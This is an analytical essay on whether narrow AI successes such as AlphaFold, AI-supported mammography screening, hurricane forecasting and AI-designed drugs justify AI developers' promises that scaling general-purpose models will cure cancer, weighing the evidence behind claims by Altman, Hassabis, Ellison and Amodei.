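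Structural biologists remain cautious about relying on predicted structures. *What Was AlphaFold?*, a newsletter from the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a group of American academics who are very critical of AI, quotes a survey from another version of Hill and Stein's paper. Asked whether they trust predicted structures enough to skip experimental validation, 29% of structural biologists said never, 42% said usually not, and 6% said always or most of the time. The newsletter also argues that a model like AlphaFold can only be right by accident, because it doesn't explain why a protein folds as it does. The blind contest is good evidence against that, since accidental successes wouldn't put predictions within an atom's width on most targets. But the newsletter is right that AlphaFold predicts the result of folding without giving a theory of it.

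### Mammography

Sweden's MASAI trial compared standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram, with reading supported by AI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one or the other. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the trial used the software, ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara. Transpara estimated each woman's risk from her images. One radiologist read the low-risk and intermediate-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones, with the software's findings to help them.

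*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the trial's three published analyses. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with double reading, a statistically significant increase of about 29%. Their reading workload fell by 44%. In the analysis of the first 80,000 women, the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

The trial mainly studied interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. News stories cite this difference as a 12% reduction.

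The reduction was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, and a difference at least this large would appear about 41% of the time by chance if AI had no effect. The researchers had designed the trial to test only whether AI-supported reading was at most 20% worse, and it narrowly met that standard because the interval stops at 18%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant, but *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026), a trade magazine article, says the researchers had noted "significant decreases".

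Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, did rise significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, but this mostly reflects the higher detection rate. Dividing the cancers found at screening by the sum of those and the interval cancers gives both percentages, or very nearly. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2, so most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have come to light within two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, and those women got an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused harm, and diagnosing those is called overdiagnosis.

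Sánchez points out that none of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The European panel thinks the extra cancers suggest a benefit, because most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but some small invasive cancers also grow too slowly to cause harm, and results from later screening rounds would be better evidence. The saving in radiologists' time is already well established, and it matters a great deal where radiologists are scarce.

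A medical system also has to work in hospitals other than those where it was tested. Researchers tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 mammograms from the British health service and found that it caught 54% of cancers, including those that appeared up to 39 months later, against 44% for the first human reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when they ran the software at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the new images differed enough from the old ones that they had to reset the threshold at which it flags a possible cancer.

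Mammography is one of the best cases in medicine, and people who promote AI tend to cite the systems that worked. Results elsewhere are more mixed. In colonoscopy, Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which software that highlights possible growths raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another study, however, doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards, perhaps because they had lost practice. A system for predicting sepsis, already in use in hospitals, scored only 0.63 in an outside test, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

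### Hurricanes

Weather forecasting meets the three conditions at least as well as protein structure does. When Google DeepMind introduced its hurricane model in June 2025, it said it had trained the model on a reconstruction of past global weather and on records of nearly 5,000 cyclones from 45 years. The model predicts a storm's path and strength over the coming days, and forecasters find out within those days whether it was right.

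The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. The news agency AFP reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that the DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and that the center ranks the model among its best tools. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths more accurately, by as much as 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well.

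The size of that lead could shrink, because part of one season contains few storms, but the improvement is large and the public can check it. Nobody has yet shown how many lives or how much money the better forecasts save, which also depends on whether people evacuate when told to. Transformer notes that progress in medicine may not be as fast, because scientists can describe the atmosphere with equations but have no equations for the body.

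### Drugs

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is one of the best-documented drug candidates designed with AI. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. One of Insilico's programs picked out the protein TNIK as a target, and another generated molecules to block it.

Xu and colleagues published the first trial in patients in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Doctors in China gave 71 people one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest single daily dose could forcefully breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. That is promising for a disease in which lung capacity normally only declines. But each of these groups had fewer than 20 people, the trial mainly tested safety, and 12 weeks is too short to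 show whether patients live longer. Many drugs look good at this stage and then fail. In 2025, Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped a treatment for a disease of the brain's blood vessels after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.

According to Transformer, no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market as of August 2026. Any count of approvals depends on what qualifies as AI discovery. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that succeeded in Phase 3 trials in 2025, came out of a programme that relied heavily on Schrödinger's software, which mostly simulates the physics of how molecules bind and uses machine learning to extend the calculations. It could be classed as AI discovery or as ordinary computer-aided chemistry.

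Nobody can yet cite an approved drug as proof that AI discovers better medicines, but this is also only weak evidence that AI doesn't help. Hill and Stein put the usual time from the start of drug discovery to approval at 10 to 15 years, and most AI drug companies started work in the 2010s or later. As more of their candidates finish trials, the better test will be whether those drugs succeed more often than other companies' drugs.

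### New materials

DeepMind's GNoME, a contested success, predicts which crystals are stable, meaning that they won't break down into other compounds. In the essay *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli, a DeepMind research leader, presents it beside AlphaFold as a breakthrough that charts "new universes of stable materials".

Merchant and colleagues announced GNoME in *Nature* in 2023. They trained neural networks on the energies of known crystals, which other researchers had calculated from quantum physics. They then used the networks to suggest new crystals, calculated the energies of the most promising ones, and added the results to the training data. This produced 2.2 million candidates, of which about 380,000 were the most stable. Laboratories had independently made 736 of them.

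The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in *Chemistry of Materials* in 2024. They found little evidence of compounds that met the "trifecta of novelty, credibility, and utility". Many predictions were close variations on known compounds, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to the word "materials", which chemists normally reserve for substances with a use. DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed to the hundreds of predicted compounds that laboratories had made.

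A related dispute concerned the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. Its researchers first reported in 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. A group including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. Among other problems, the predictions assumed that different metal atoms would be arranged in order, but in real crystals they often mix at random. Many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known ones in which the metals were mixed.

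GNoME had a large dataset and a precise output, but its check covered only part of what its developers promised in the announcement. The energy calculations can show that a crystal should be stable at very low temperature, but not that a chemist can make it or that it would work well in a battery. The 736 matches are evidence that the method finds crystals that can exist, but because laboratories made those crystals independently, the matches don't show that GNoME led anyone to a useful material.

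| System | Data | Check | Proven benefit | Unproven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | About 100,000 experimentally solved proteins and billions of sequences | Blind contest against unpublished experiments | Accurate shapes for most proteins; faster experiments; more research on neglected proteins | More or better drugs |
| Transpara in the MASAI trial | Mammograms | Randomised trial with 105,934 women | 44% less reading; more cancers found; interval cancers no more than 20% worse | Fewer interval cancers; fewer deaths; no rise in overdiagnosis |
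| DeepMind's hurricane model | Reconstructed global weather and nearly 5,000 past cyclones | The storm itself, within days | Better forecasts of storm paths | Lives and money saved |
| Rentosertib | Biological and chemical data that Insilico used to choose a target and a molecule | Placebo-controlled trial with 71 patients | Early signs of better lung capacity over 12 weeks | Longer life; success in a large trial; an advantage over drugs found in other ways |
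| GNoME | Calculated energies of known crystals | Further energy calculations; 736 matches with crystals made independently | A long list of crystals that are probably stable | How many are new, possible to make and useful |

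## How do AI developers use these successes?

Developers of general-purpose models talk about curing disease in speeches, interviews and blog posts, sometimes citing AlphaFold or another narrow system as evidence and sometimes citing nothing. Some argue for the same data centres without mentioning medicine. A statement uses the success of narrow machine learning only if it relies on one of the four links described earlier: a shared name, method, maker or hardware.

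### The Stargate launch

On 21 January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a company that intended to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. Altman joined him at the White House with Larry Ellison, chairman of the software company Oracle, and Masayoshi Son, head of the investment company SoftBank.

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) makes the written case for Stargate without relying on medicine. It justifies the spending with American leadership in AI, hundreds of thousands of jobs, economic growth and national security, and calls the project a critical step towards AGI.

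In the official transcript, Trump's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), Ellison speaks first and describes software that reads electronic health records, so that a doctor on a reservation could see how a leading cancer hospital would treat the same patient. General-purpose models are good at reading and summarising text, so this claim does not depend on the successes of narrow systems. Son predicts that AGI will arrive very soon and that a still more capable AI will follow. Altman says he has little to add, and speaks about AGI, jobs and a new industry.

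Trump then said he had heard "so many positive things" about AI in medical research, and asked how it would help against cancer and other diseases. Altman suggested that the other two could say more, but predicted that "we will see diseases get cured at an unprecedented rate". He did not give a date or cite a system. Someone had evidently already made Trump this promise, and Altman was under some pressure to repeat it. This resembles the stage van Lente describes in which others have accepted a promise and expect the promoter to fulfil it.

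Ellison asked to answer as well. He described a blood test that would find fragments of tumours early, followed by an mRNA vaccine designed for the individual patient, which robots could make in about 48 hours. He said "using AI" three times about the blood test and once about manufacturing, but not about designing the vaccine, the step where cancer-vaccine makers rely on machine learning to rank the tumour's mutations. The 48 hours would cover only manufacturing, and Moderna's vaccine also needed nine years of trials.

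Ellison, speaking at the launch of the data-centre company Stargate, said that this work used tools Altman and Son were providing. If OpenAI's models did part of the work, that would be evidence about general-purpose models, but he did not say what they did. Without that detail, the vaccine is connected to Stargate because both are called "AI" and use the same kind of hardware.

The Free Press Journal made the promise even firmer in the headline of *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says Joint AI Venture With Oracle And SoftBank*, which says the venture "Will Cure Cancer". Altman had talked about what would happen as the technology progressed, but had not said that Stargate would cure anything.

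### Ten gigawatts

Altman used the hope of curing cancer to argue for more computing power in *Abundant Intelligence*, his post of 23 September 2025. He suggested that with ten gigawatts of computing power, AI might work out how to cure cancer, or might provide personal tutoring for every student on earth. He wrote that a shortage of computing power would force OpenAI to choose between the two, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build."

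The choice is real only if computing power is the main limit on both tutoring and cancer research. That is plausible for tutoring, because a billion students asking questions every day would need a great many chips. Altman gives no reason to think it is true of cancer research, which also needs laboratory experiments and trials. He does not say that OpenAI would reserve a particular share of the ten gigawatts for cancer research. Later in the post he gives a commercial reason for the expansion, calling more computing power "the literal key to increasing revenue".

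Altman's sentence about cancer starts with "maybe", but The Independent wrote that AI could be "close to curing cancer".

In July 2026 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, argued in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that demand justified more data centres, and she did not promise any cures. OpenAI had more than a billion active users and two million business customers, and it had just cut the price of one model by 80%. Friar writes that OpenAI bases its investment decisions on evidence such as growth in users, commitments from large customers, and revenue.

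OpenAI has an ordinary business case for building as much data-centre capacity as customers will pay for. The prospect of curing cancer could justify building more than that, or building it faster and with fewer restrictions, because people would be dying in the meantime.

### Hassabis and AlphaFold

Demis Hassabis has a stronger record to cite than Altman or Ellison, since his company made AlphaFold and he shared a Nobel Prize for it. In April 2025 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that AI might help cure all disease, perhaps within a decade or so. He said that designing a drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might reduce the time to months or even weeks. Fanatical Futurist (2025), a technology blog, quotes him as saying that this sounds incredible, but "that's also what people used to think about protein structures."

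AlphaFold shows that experts can be wrong about which problems are out of reach. But the ten years include trials in people, which faster design would not shorten. The analogy also does not show which other problems will turn out to be like protein structure.

In that passage, Hassabis may have been forecasting what specialised tools, rather than general-purpose AI, will achieve. He also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind and builds such tools for designing drugs. A forecast about those tools can reasonably be based on AlphaFold, an earlier system they build on. Isomorphic has 18 or 19 drug programmes, according to *Do Not Disturb My Circles* (Dubach, 2026).

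Viewers would have found the distinction hard to see, though, because everything in the programme was called AI and came from one company. CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* reports that in the same interview Hassabis predicted AGI in five to ten years and discussed training Gemini to book tickets. The reporter also tried Astra, a DeepMind assistant that can see and talk.

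Two months later Hassabis explicitly connected cures with general-purpose AI. Belsunces Gonçalves quotes a June 2025 interview in which he said that AGI could solve "root-node problems", such as curing terrible diseases and finding new sources of energy. A root-node problem is one whose solution opens up new branches of research. In Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a conversation with a Google executive, he used the same term for protein folding, which AlphaFold solved. The shared term and developer link AlphaFold's success to the promise of AGI, although AlphaFold is a specialised system.

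Hassabis also makes the best argument for a shared method in the 2026 conversation. He points out that an average protein could fold in roughly 10<sup>300</sup> ways and that the board game Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, both too many for any computer to check. AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo learned which possibilities were plausible and searched only those. Hassabis suspects this works because most things in nature, from cells to the orbits of planets, have stable structures that a neural network can learn. He thinks Veo 3, a Google model that generates video, has learned some of the physics of liquids and reflections by training on billions of videos.

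If he is right, AlphaFold succeeded partly because of a general fact about nature, and other neural networks might well succeed for the same reason. This is a much better argument than a shared name. But Hassabis then limits it. With current techniques, DeepMind looks for problems with three features:

- an enormous number of possible answers, too many to check one by one
- enough data to learn from, or a simulator that can generate more
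- a clear objective, such as winning a game or minimising the energy of a molecule

Finding a molecule that sticks tightly to a known protein might qualify, but "cure all disease" does not, because it is many different problems, and for some of them nobody has the data or knows what to optimise. Hassabis also calls it an "open empirical question" whether scaling today's models will be enough to reach AGI, and he expects AI to serve mainly as a tool for human scientists over the next decade or so.

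He was more careful in an academic journal article with a Google colleague than he was on television. Brown and Michael noticed the same habit in scientists who were raising money. But television producers also shorten interviews and may prefer the boldest lines, which could explain part of the difference.

### Could more AlphaFolds have come first?

In August 2025 Hassabis told the Guardian that if it had been up to him, DeepMind would have kept AI in the laboratory longer, built "more things like AlphaFold" and perhaps cured cancer. Dubach quotes this and later remarks in which Hassabis says he would have preferred to approach AGI slowly, like the scientists at the physics laboratory CERN, even if that took an extra decade or two.

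Hassabis's remark is useful evidence because he heads a company that builds both narrow scientific systems and general-purpose products. He evidently regards these as separate paths and thinks the narrow one could have come first, in which case people might have cured cancer before chatbots became a mass product. The remark doesn't show that they would have, since he was speaking loosely about a hypothetical past. He also still wanted to build AGI eventually.

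Dubach argues that the industry has misallocated its money. Dubach estimates that training AlphaFold 2 cost under $1 million, while training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million. AlphaFold 2's training probably cost even less, because Dubach counts 128 chips, whereas Jumper and colleagues reported 128 cores. But neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments, and AlphaFold's also excludes the cost of the Protein Data Bank, which others had already paid for.

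Dubach acknowledges that Google's profits pay for DeepMind's research and that revenue from Gemini helps to justify the budget. Hassabis has said that commercial competition brought faster progress and wide public access to good models. Dubach replies that DeepMind already had Google's money when it made AlphaFold, and that competition made it lose its focus on science. The point about AlphaFold seems right, since DeepMind finished it two years before ChatGPT appeared. It is harder to know whether Google would have kept funding DeepMind so generously if it had never made a popular product.

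### The dog's vaccine

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also shared the story of the dog's cancer vaccine that Weil and Altman promoted. Unlike the claims about Stargate, this story concerns what a general-purpose model did.

Demsas (2026) writes in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* that ChatGPT helped the dog's owner find the right people, machines and techniques, but did not make the vaccine or cure the dog. A patient with a rare disease might value that kind of help a great deal. But scientists and laboratories still had to make the vaccine, and the owner also used AlphaFold, a narrow system.

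It is also unclear how much the treatment helped the dog. Demsas writes that it extended the dog's life, while The Decoder reported no evidence that the vaccine had worked. One case can't settle this, because nobody knows how long the dog would have lived without the treatment. The story supports the claim that ChatGPT can guide a determined amateur through an unfamiliar field, but it is almost no evidence that a larger version of ChatGPT would discover cures.

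### Different routes to a cure

Demsas points out that the leaders of AI companies mean different things when they talk about curing cancer. Hassabis usually means specialised tools that speed up the study of proteins and the design of drugs. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, means general-purpose models that help build better models until one is capable enough to solve the problem. Demsas finds this idea in Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's post emphasises computing power.

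These accounts support different kinds of spending. Someone who believed Hassabis's version might pay for new biological datasets as good as the Protein Data Bank, which would not require gigawatt data centres. Amodei's version is a reason to spend on training general-purpose models, and Altman's is a reason to spend on chips and power stations. AlphaFold is good evidence for the first policy, but using it to support the other two requires an additional argument.

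The meaning of "cure" also varies. Demsas explains that epidemiologists may call a group of patients cured if, after five years, their survival is indistinguishable from that of the general population. Nearly everyone with breast cancer that has not spread survives for five years, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has spread to distant parts of the body. By this definition, software that reads mammograms could help "cure" many women by finding cancer earlier, without a new drug. However, the measure can be misleading because earlier diagnosis raises five-year survival even when nobody lives longer.

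| Date | Speaker | Claim or reason | Link to narrow systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI and SoftBank, in writing | Jobs, security, American leadership | None; no mention of medicine |
| January 2025 | Altman, answering Trump | Diseases cured at an unprecedented rate | Shared name at most; no evidence cited |
| January 2025 | Ellison | Cancer vaccine made in 48 hours | Shared name and hardware |
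| April 2025 | Hassabis, on television | Drugs designed in weeks; perhaps an end to disease | None for specialised tools; shared name and maker if applied to Gemini or AGI |
| June 2025 | Hassabis | AGI cures terrible diseases | Shared maker |
| September 2025 | Altman | Ten gigawatts might be enough to cure cancer | Shared hardware |
| 2026 | Hassabis, in a journal | Neural networks can learn many natural systems | Shared method |
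| 2026 | Brockman | ChatGPT helped to treat a dog's cancer | Mostly none; the evidence concerns ChatGPT |
| July 2026 | Friar | Growing demand and falling prices | None; no promise of cures |

The table illustrates the ways developers talk but does not show how often they use each. Its statements are prominent ones, and reporters are more likely to repeat a promise to cure cancer than a paragraph about prices. No researcher appears to have published a systematic text analysis of what AI developers say about cures. The closest study, by Belsunces Gonçalves, is a theoretical paper that draws on selected statements about AGI without sampling or counting them.

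A proper study would collect everything a fixed list of companies published over a fixed period, including investor documents, and have two people sort each statement independently. It would have to use the original wording, because newspapers sometimes leave out qualifiers such as "maybe". It would also have to record who raised the subject, because Altman made his prediction at the White House in answer to a question.

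### Belief and interest

The charitable explanation for these promises is that the speakers believe them and naturally cite the best evidence they have when asking for people's trust. Hassabis calls improving health the benefit he most wants from his work, and says he has dreamed of simulating a living cell for more than twenty years. DeepMind gave away its predictions for 200 million proteins rather than trying to sell them. OpenAI's non-profit foundation has initially committed $25 billion to curing diseases and helping society withstand the risks of AI.

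In 2025 the AI Now Institute, an American research group that criticises the power of large technology companies, called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It objects that such an abstract and absolute goal takes priority over every other goal, and that people excuse the harm AI does now because they expect AGI to supply solutions. One of its examples is Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed concern about AI's energy use because he thought people would not cooperate well enough to solve climate change. On that view, AGI is the best hope, so companies should go ahead with building data centres.

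AI Now adds that earlier promoters of technical fixes at least had to show how the technology would solve the problem, while promoters of AGI mostly assert that everything will change. That describes Son's speech at the White House quite well. It is less fair to Hassabis, who explains which problems suit his methods and which limits remain. AlphaFold is also a partial answer to the complaint, because it is an example of AI solving a hard scientific problem. Citing it makes a promise about AGI more persuasive, but also easier to examine, since one can ask whether the example applies to the system that needs funding.

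Both explanations can be true of the same person. Altman may sincerely expect AI to cure cancer and also know that saying so helps OpenAI build.

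## Do successes with narrow systems support the case for scaling general models?

AlphaFold's success is a reason to build larger general-purpose models only if those models share whatever made AlphaFold work (premise 2 of the borrowed promise) and gain more of it as they get larger (premise 3). Defenders of premise 2 usually cite a shared method, chips or staff, and they can now also cite general-purpose models that operate narrow tools.

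### What AlphaFold shares with a chatbot

The shared method is the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translation. Its attention mechanism weighs every part of the input against every other part. This suits sentences, in which a word's meaning may depend on a distant word, and proteins, in which two amino acids far apart on the chain may touch once it folds. According to *AI-Driven Deep Learning Techniques in Protein Structure Prediction*, AlphaFold 2 is a transformer network, whereas the first AlphaFold mainly used an older design. An idea from language research therefore helped solve an old problem in biology, and it is reasonable to expect more such transfers.

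DeepMind built geometry into AlphaFold's network. The network updates its table of amino acid pairs using three amino acids at a time, because the distances between any three points must form a triangle. Chatbots have no such component. GNoME, DeepMind's crystal predictor, used a different kind of network that treats atoms as points joined by links. Both systems are neural networks that learned from plenty of good data, which is a better argument for collecting data than for enlarging chatbots.

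Protein language models are a closer parallel because developers train them on protein sequences much as they train chatbots on text. In 2022, researchers at Meta compared versions of one such model with 8 million to 15 billion parameters. The larger versions predicted protein shapes better, though still less accurately than AlphaFold 2. So scaling can work in biology, but this was a narrow model trained on biological data, and the obvious lesson is to build larger protein models.

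The research group Epoch AI estimates that the leading protein language models are trained with about ten times as much computing power as specialised models such as AlphaFold. Since 2022 the largest specialised models have grown about 2.2-fold a year. That estimate is based on only 17 models, and the true rate could be anywhere from 1.1 to 7.4. Villalobos and Atanasov, also of Epoch AI, describe fast growth in biological models from 2017 to 2021 and a notable slowdown afterwards. A shortage of good data may explain the slowdown, but so could smaller budgets.

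Shared chips connect narrow systems to general models only weakly, because the amounts of computation are so different. Jumper and colleagues trained one AlphaFold 2 model on 128 cores, or 64 chips, for about eleven days. Google rates each chip at 123 trillion operations a second, so even at full speed they could have performed only about 7.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, that total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Another contributor to the thread noted that, because the report says "most", Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

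| | AlphaFold 2 | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | At most about 7.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations for one model | Up to 10<sup>26</sup> operations for most 2026 Claude models |
| Training data | About 100,000 solved proteins, 350,000 predicted ones and databases of related sequences | More than 15 trillion fragments of words for Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024); Anthropic does not publish a comparable figure |
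| Output | Coordinates of atoms | Text, code and instructions to other software |

A Claude model at the limit would have used about 13,000 times as much computation as one AlphaFold 2 model. DeepMind's finished system used five such models, and the team ran many experiments first. But even if those experiments used a hundred times as much computation as a single training run, the Claude model would still have used more than a hundred times as much as the whole project. By a rough calculation, a ten-gigawatt site full of the Nvidia H100 chips that companies were buying in 2023 could in theory repeat AlphaFold 2's main training run in a second or two, so Altman's ten gigawatts would mostly serve other purposes.

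AlphaFold can't be evidence that a model meant to do everything a biologist does needs more computation than one that predicts protein shapes, though defenders of scaling could argue this and may well be right.

The comparison also complicates premise 3. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, so most of the Claude models of 2026 used at most about five times as much, yet they can do far more. Much of the improvement must have come from better methods, which means that an extra gigawatt won't add a predictable amount of ability. Chips still matter, because finding better methods takes experiments that also use computing power.

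Pretraining loss is a good measure of what larger training runs achieve in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. A lower loss means better predictions. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The curve falls over time, as OpenAI's does, and Kaplan writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Nobody has a comparable curve that connects computing power with new medicines.

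Shared staff are a real connection between narrow systems and general models. Oriol Vinyals and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who co-authored the AlphaFold 2 paper, went on to lead work on Gemini. People who know how to train one large network usually know a good deal about training another. But they cannot work full-time on both kinds of system, and Hassabis has said he would have preferred DeepMind to build more systems like AlphaFold first. Shared staff could therefore be a reason to worry that general-purpose models are taking talent away from science.

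The most convincing link is that general-purpose models can now run narrow tools, as Claude did when it designed proteins in August 2026. This makes premise 2 less important, because the two kinds of system don't have to be alike if one can use the other. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools like AlphaFold, for jobs such as reviewing the literature, writing and coding. These jobs are useful, but the number of acknowledgements is weak evidence of how much a tool contributed. If the general-purpose model mostly writes the code that runs AlphaFold, a much larger one may add little.

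### Results of their own

In mathematics, the case for scaling general-purpose models no longer needs to rely on the successes of narrow systems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer checked it, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

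On 20 November the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up in the Navier-Stokes equations with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they did the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. The mathematician Terence Tao described both proofs in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

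Credit for the September proof is disputed. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute affects how much credit the agents deserve for the idea, but not whether the proof is correct.

General-purpose models have also become very good at calculations in physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists, on subjects from fluid flow to gravity. In one, an agent has to find how widely spaced the first disturbances are when a fluid flows over a flat plate, by setting up a three-dimensional simulation, solving the Navier–Stokes equations numerically and measuring the result. A world expert would need about a day or less for a typical problem, and experts in neighbouring specialties would need much longer.

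OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own programs, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of under $3. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found errors in the experts' solutions. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got 46, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got 34, and the two open-weight models got 27 and 21. Without web search, Astra still got 46, probably because it had memorised much of the literature.

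This is fairly good evidence for premise 3 in one area, since the stronger models did much more with similar tools. It is not a clean test of scaling, because the five models differ in many ways besides size and attempted the full set of problems only once under each condition. The problems were also what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" research, which uses known techniques to extend a known result. They write that agents had not yet achieved a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Researchers must choose a theory and a question about it before they have a concrete calculation to do, and Chandra and colleagues found that agents asked to propose new problems tended to fix on uninteresting details.

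The best-known biological example is harder to judge. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial immune system that scientists adapted to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reported that nobody yet knew what the system did.

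Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Claude's reported discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026). Even if Claude found the system independently, it searched data that biologists had already collected, and finding out what the enzymes do takes laboratory experiments.

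### Answers that are quick to check

Most of these results come from work in which somebody can check an answer quickly, as when a computer checks a formal proof or a physicist compares a number with the correct one. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. When they and their collaborators had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

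Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the gap. A model can attempt a programming problem thousands of times and get an immediate reward whenever the program works. This kind of training is much harder when success is vague or takes years to appear. In a test summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of their designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although they were improving exponentially on some other tasks.

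General-purpose models can also fail at things that narrow systems do well. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best models nearly always got a single question right, but the top five averaged only 85.8% when they had to answer closely related questions consistently correctly. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A specialised program's success at reading mammograms is therefore not a good reason for a hospital to trust a chatbot with them.

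Demsas reports that Kelsey Piper, a journalist at The Argument, expects AI to transform the world but is sceptical about what it can do for cancer research, because language models are good at verifiable tasks and curing cancer involves many unverifiable ones. "Unverifiable" is a little too strong. A clinical trial does show whether a drug works, but it takes years and hundreds or thousands of patients, so a developer cannot use trials to score millions of practice attempts by a model. Other parts of cancer research are quick to check, such as whether a molecule sticks to a protein or whether a program reads a DNA sequence correctly. AI is likely to improve faster at those parts, but it is unclear how much that would speed up cancer research overall.

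### Amodei's case for biology

The fullest argument that it would speed up a great deal comes from Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024. Amodei starts by assuming that "powerful AI" exists, and asks what would happen in the next five to ten years. He repeats the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where powerful AI is a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. So the essay doesn't try to prove that scaling will produce such a model. It argues that a model of this kind, once built, would transform medicine:

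1. Progress needs several ingredients, and more of one helps only until another runs short. An air force with too few planes gains little by hiring pilots. One should therefore ask how much extra intelligence would help with each task.
2. In biology, scarce data, slow experiments, the complexity of living things and the rules for trials would hold intelligence back at first. Over time, intelligence would find ways around many of them, for example by inventing laboratory tests that replace experiments on animals.
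3. A few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Most are new ways of measuring or altering living things.
4. More talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often, and many do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.
5. Powerful AI could therefore achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

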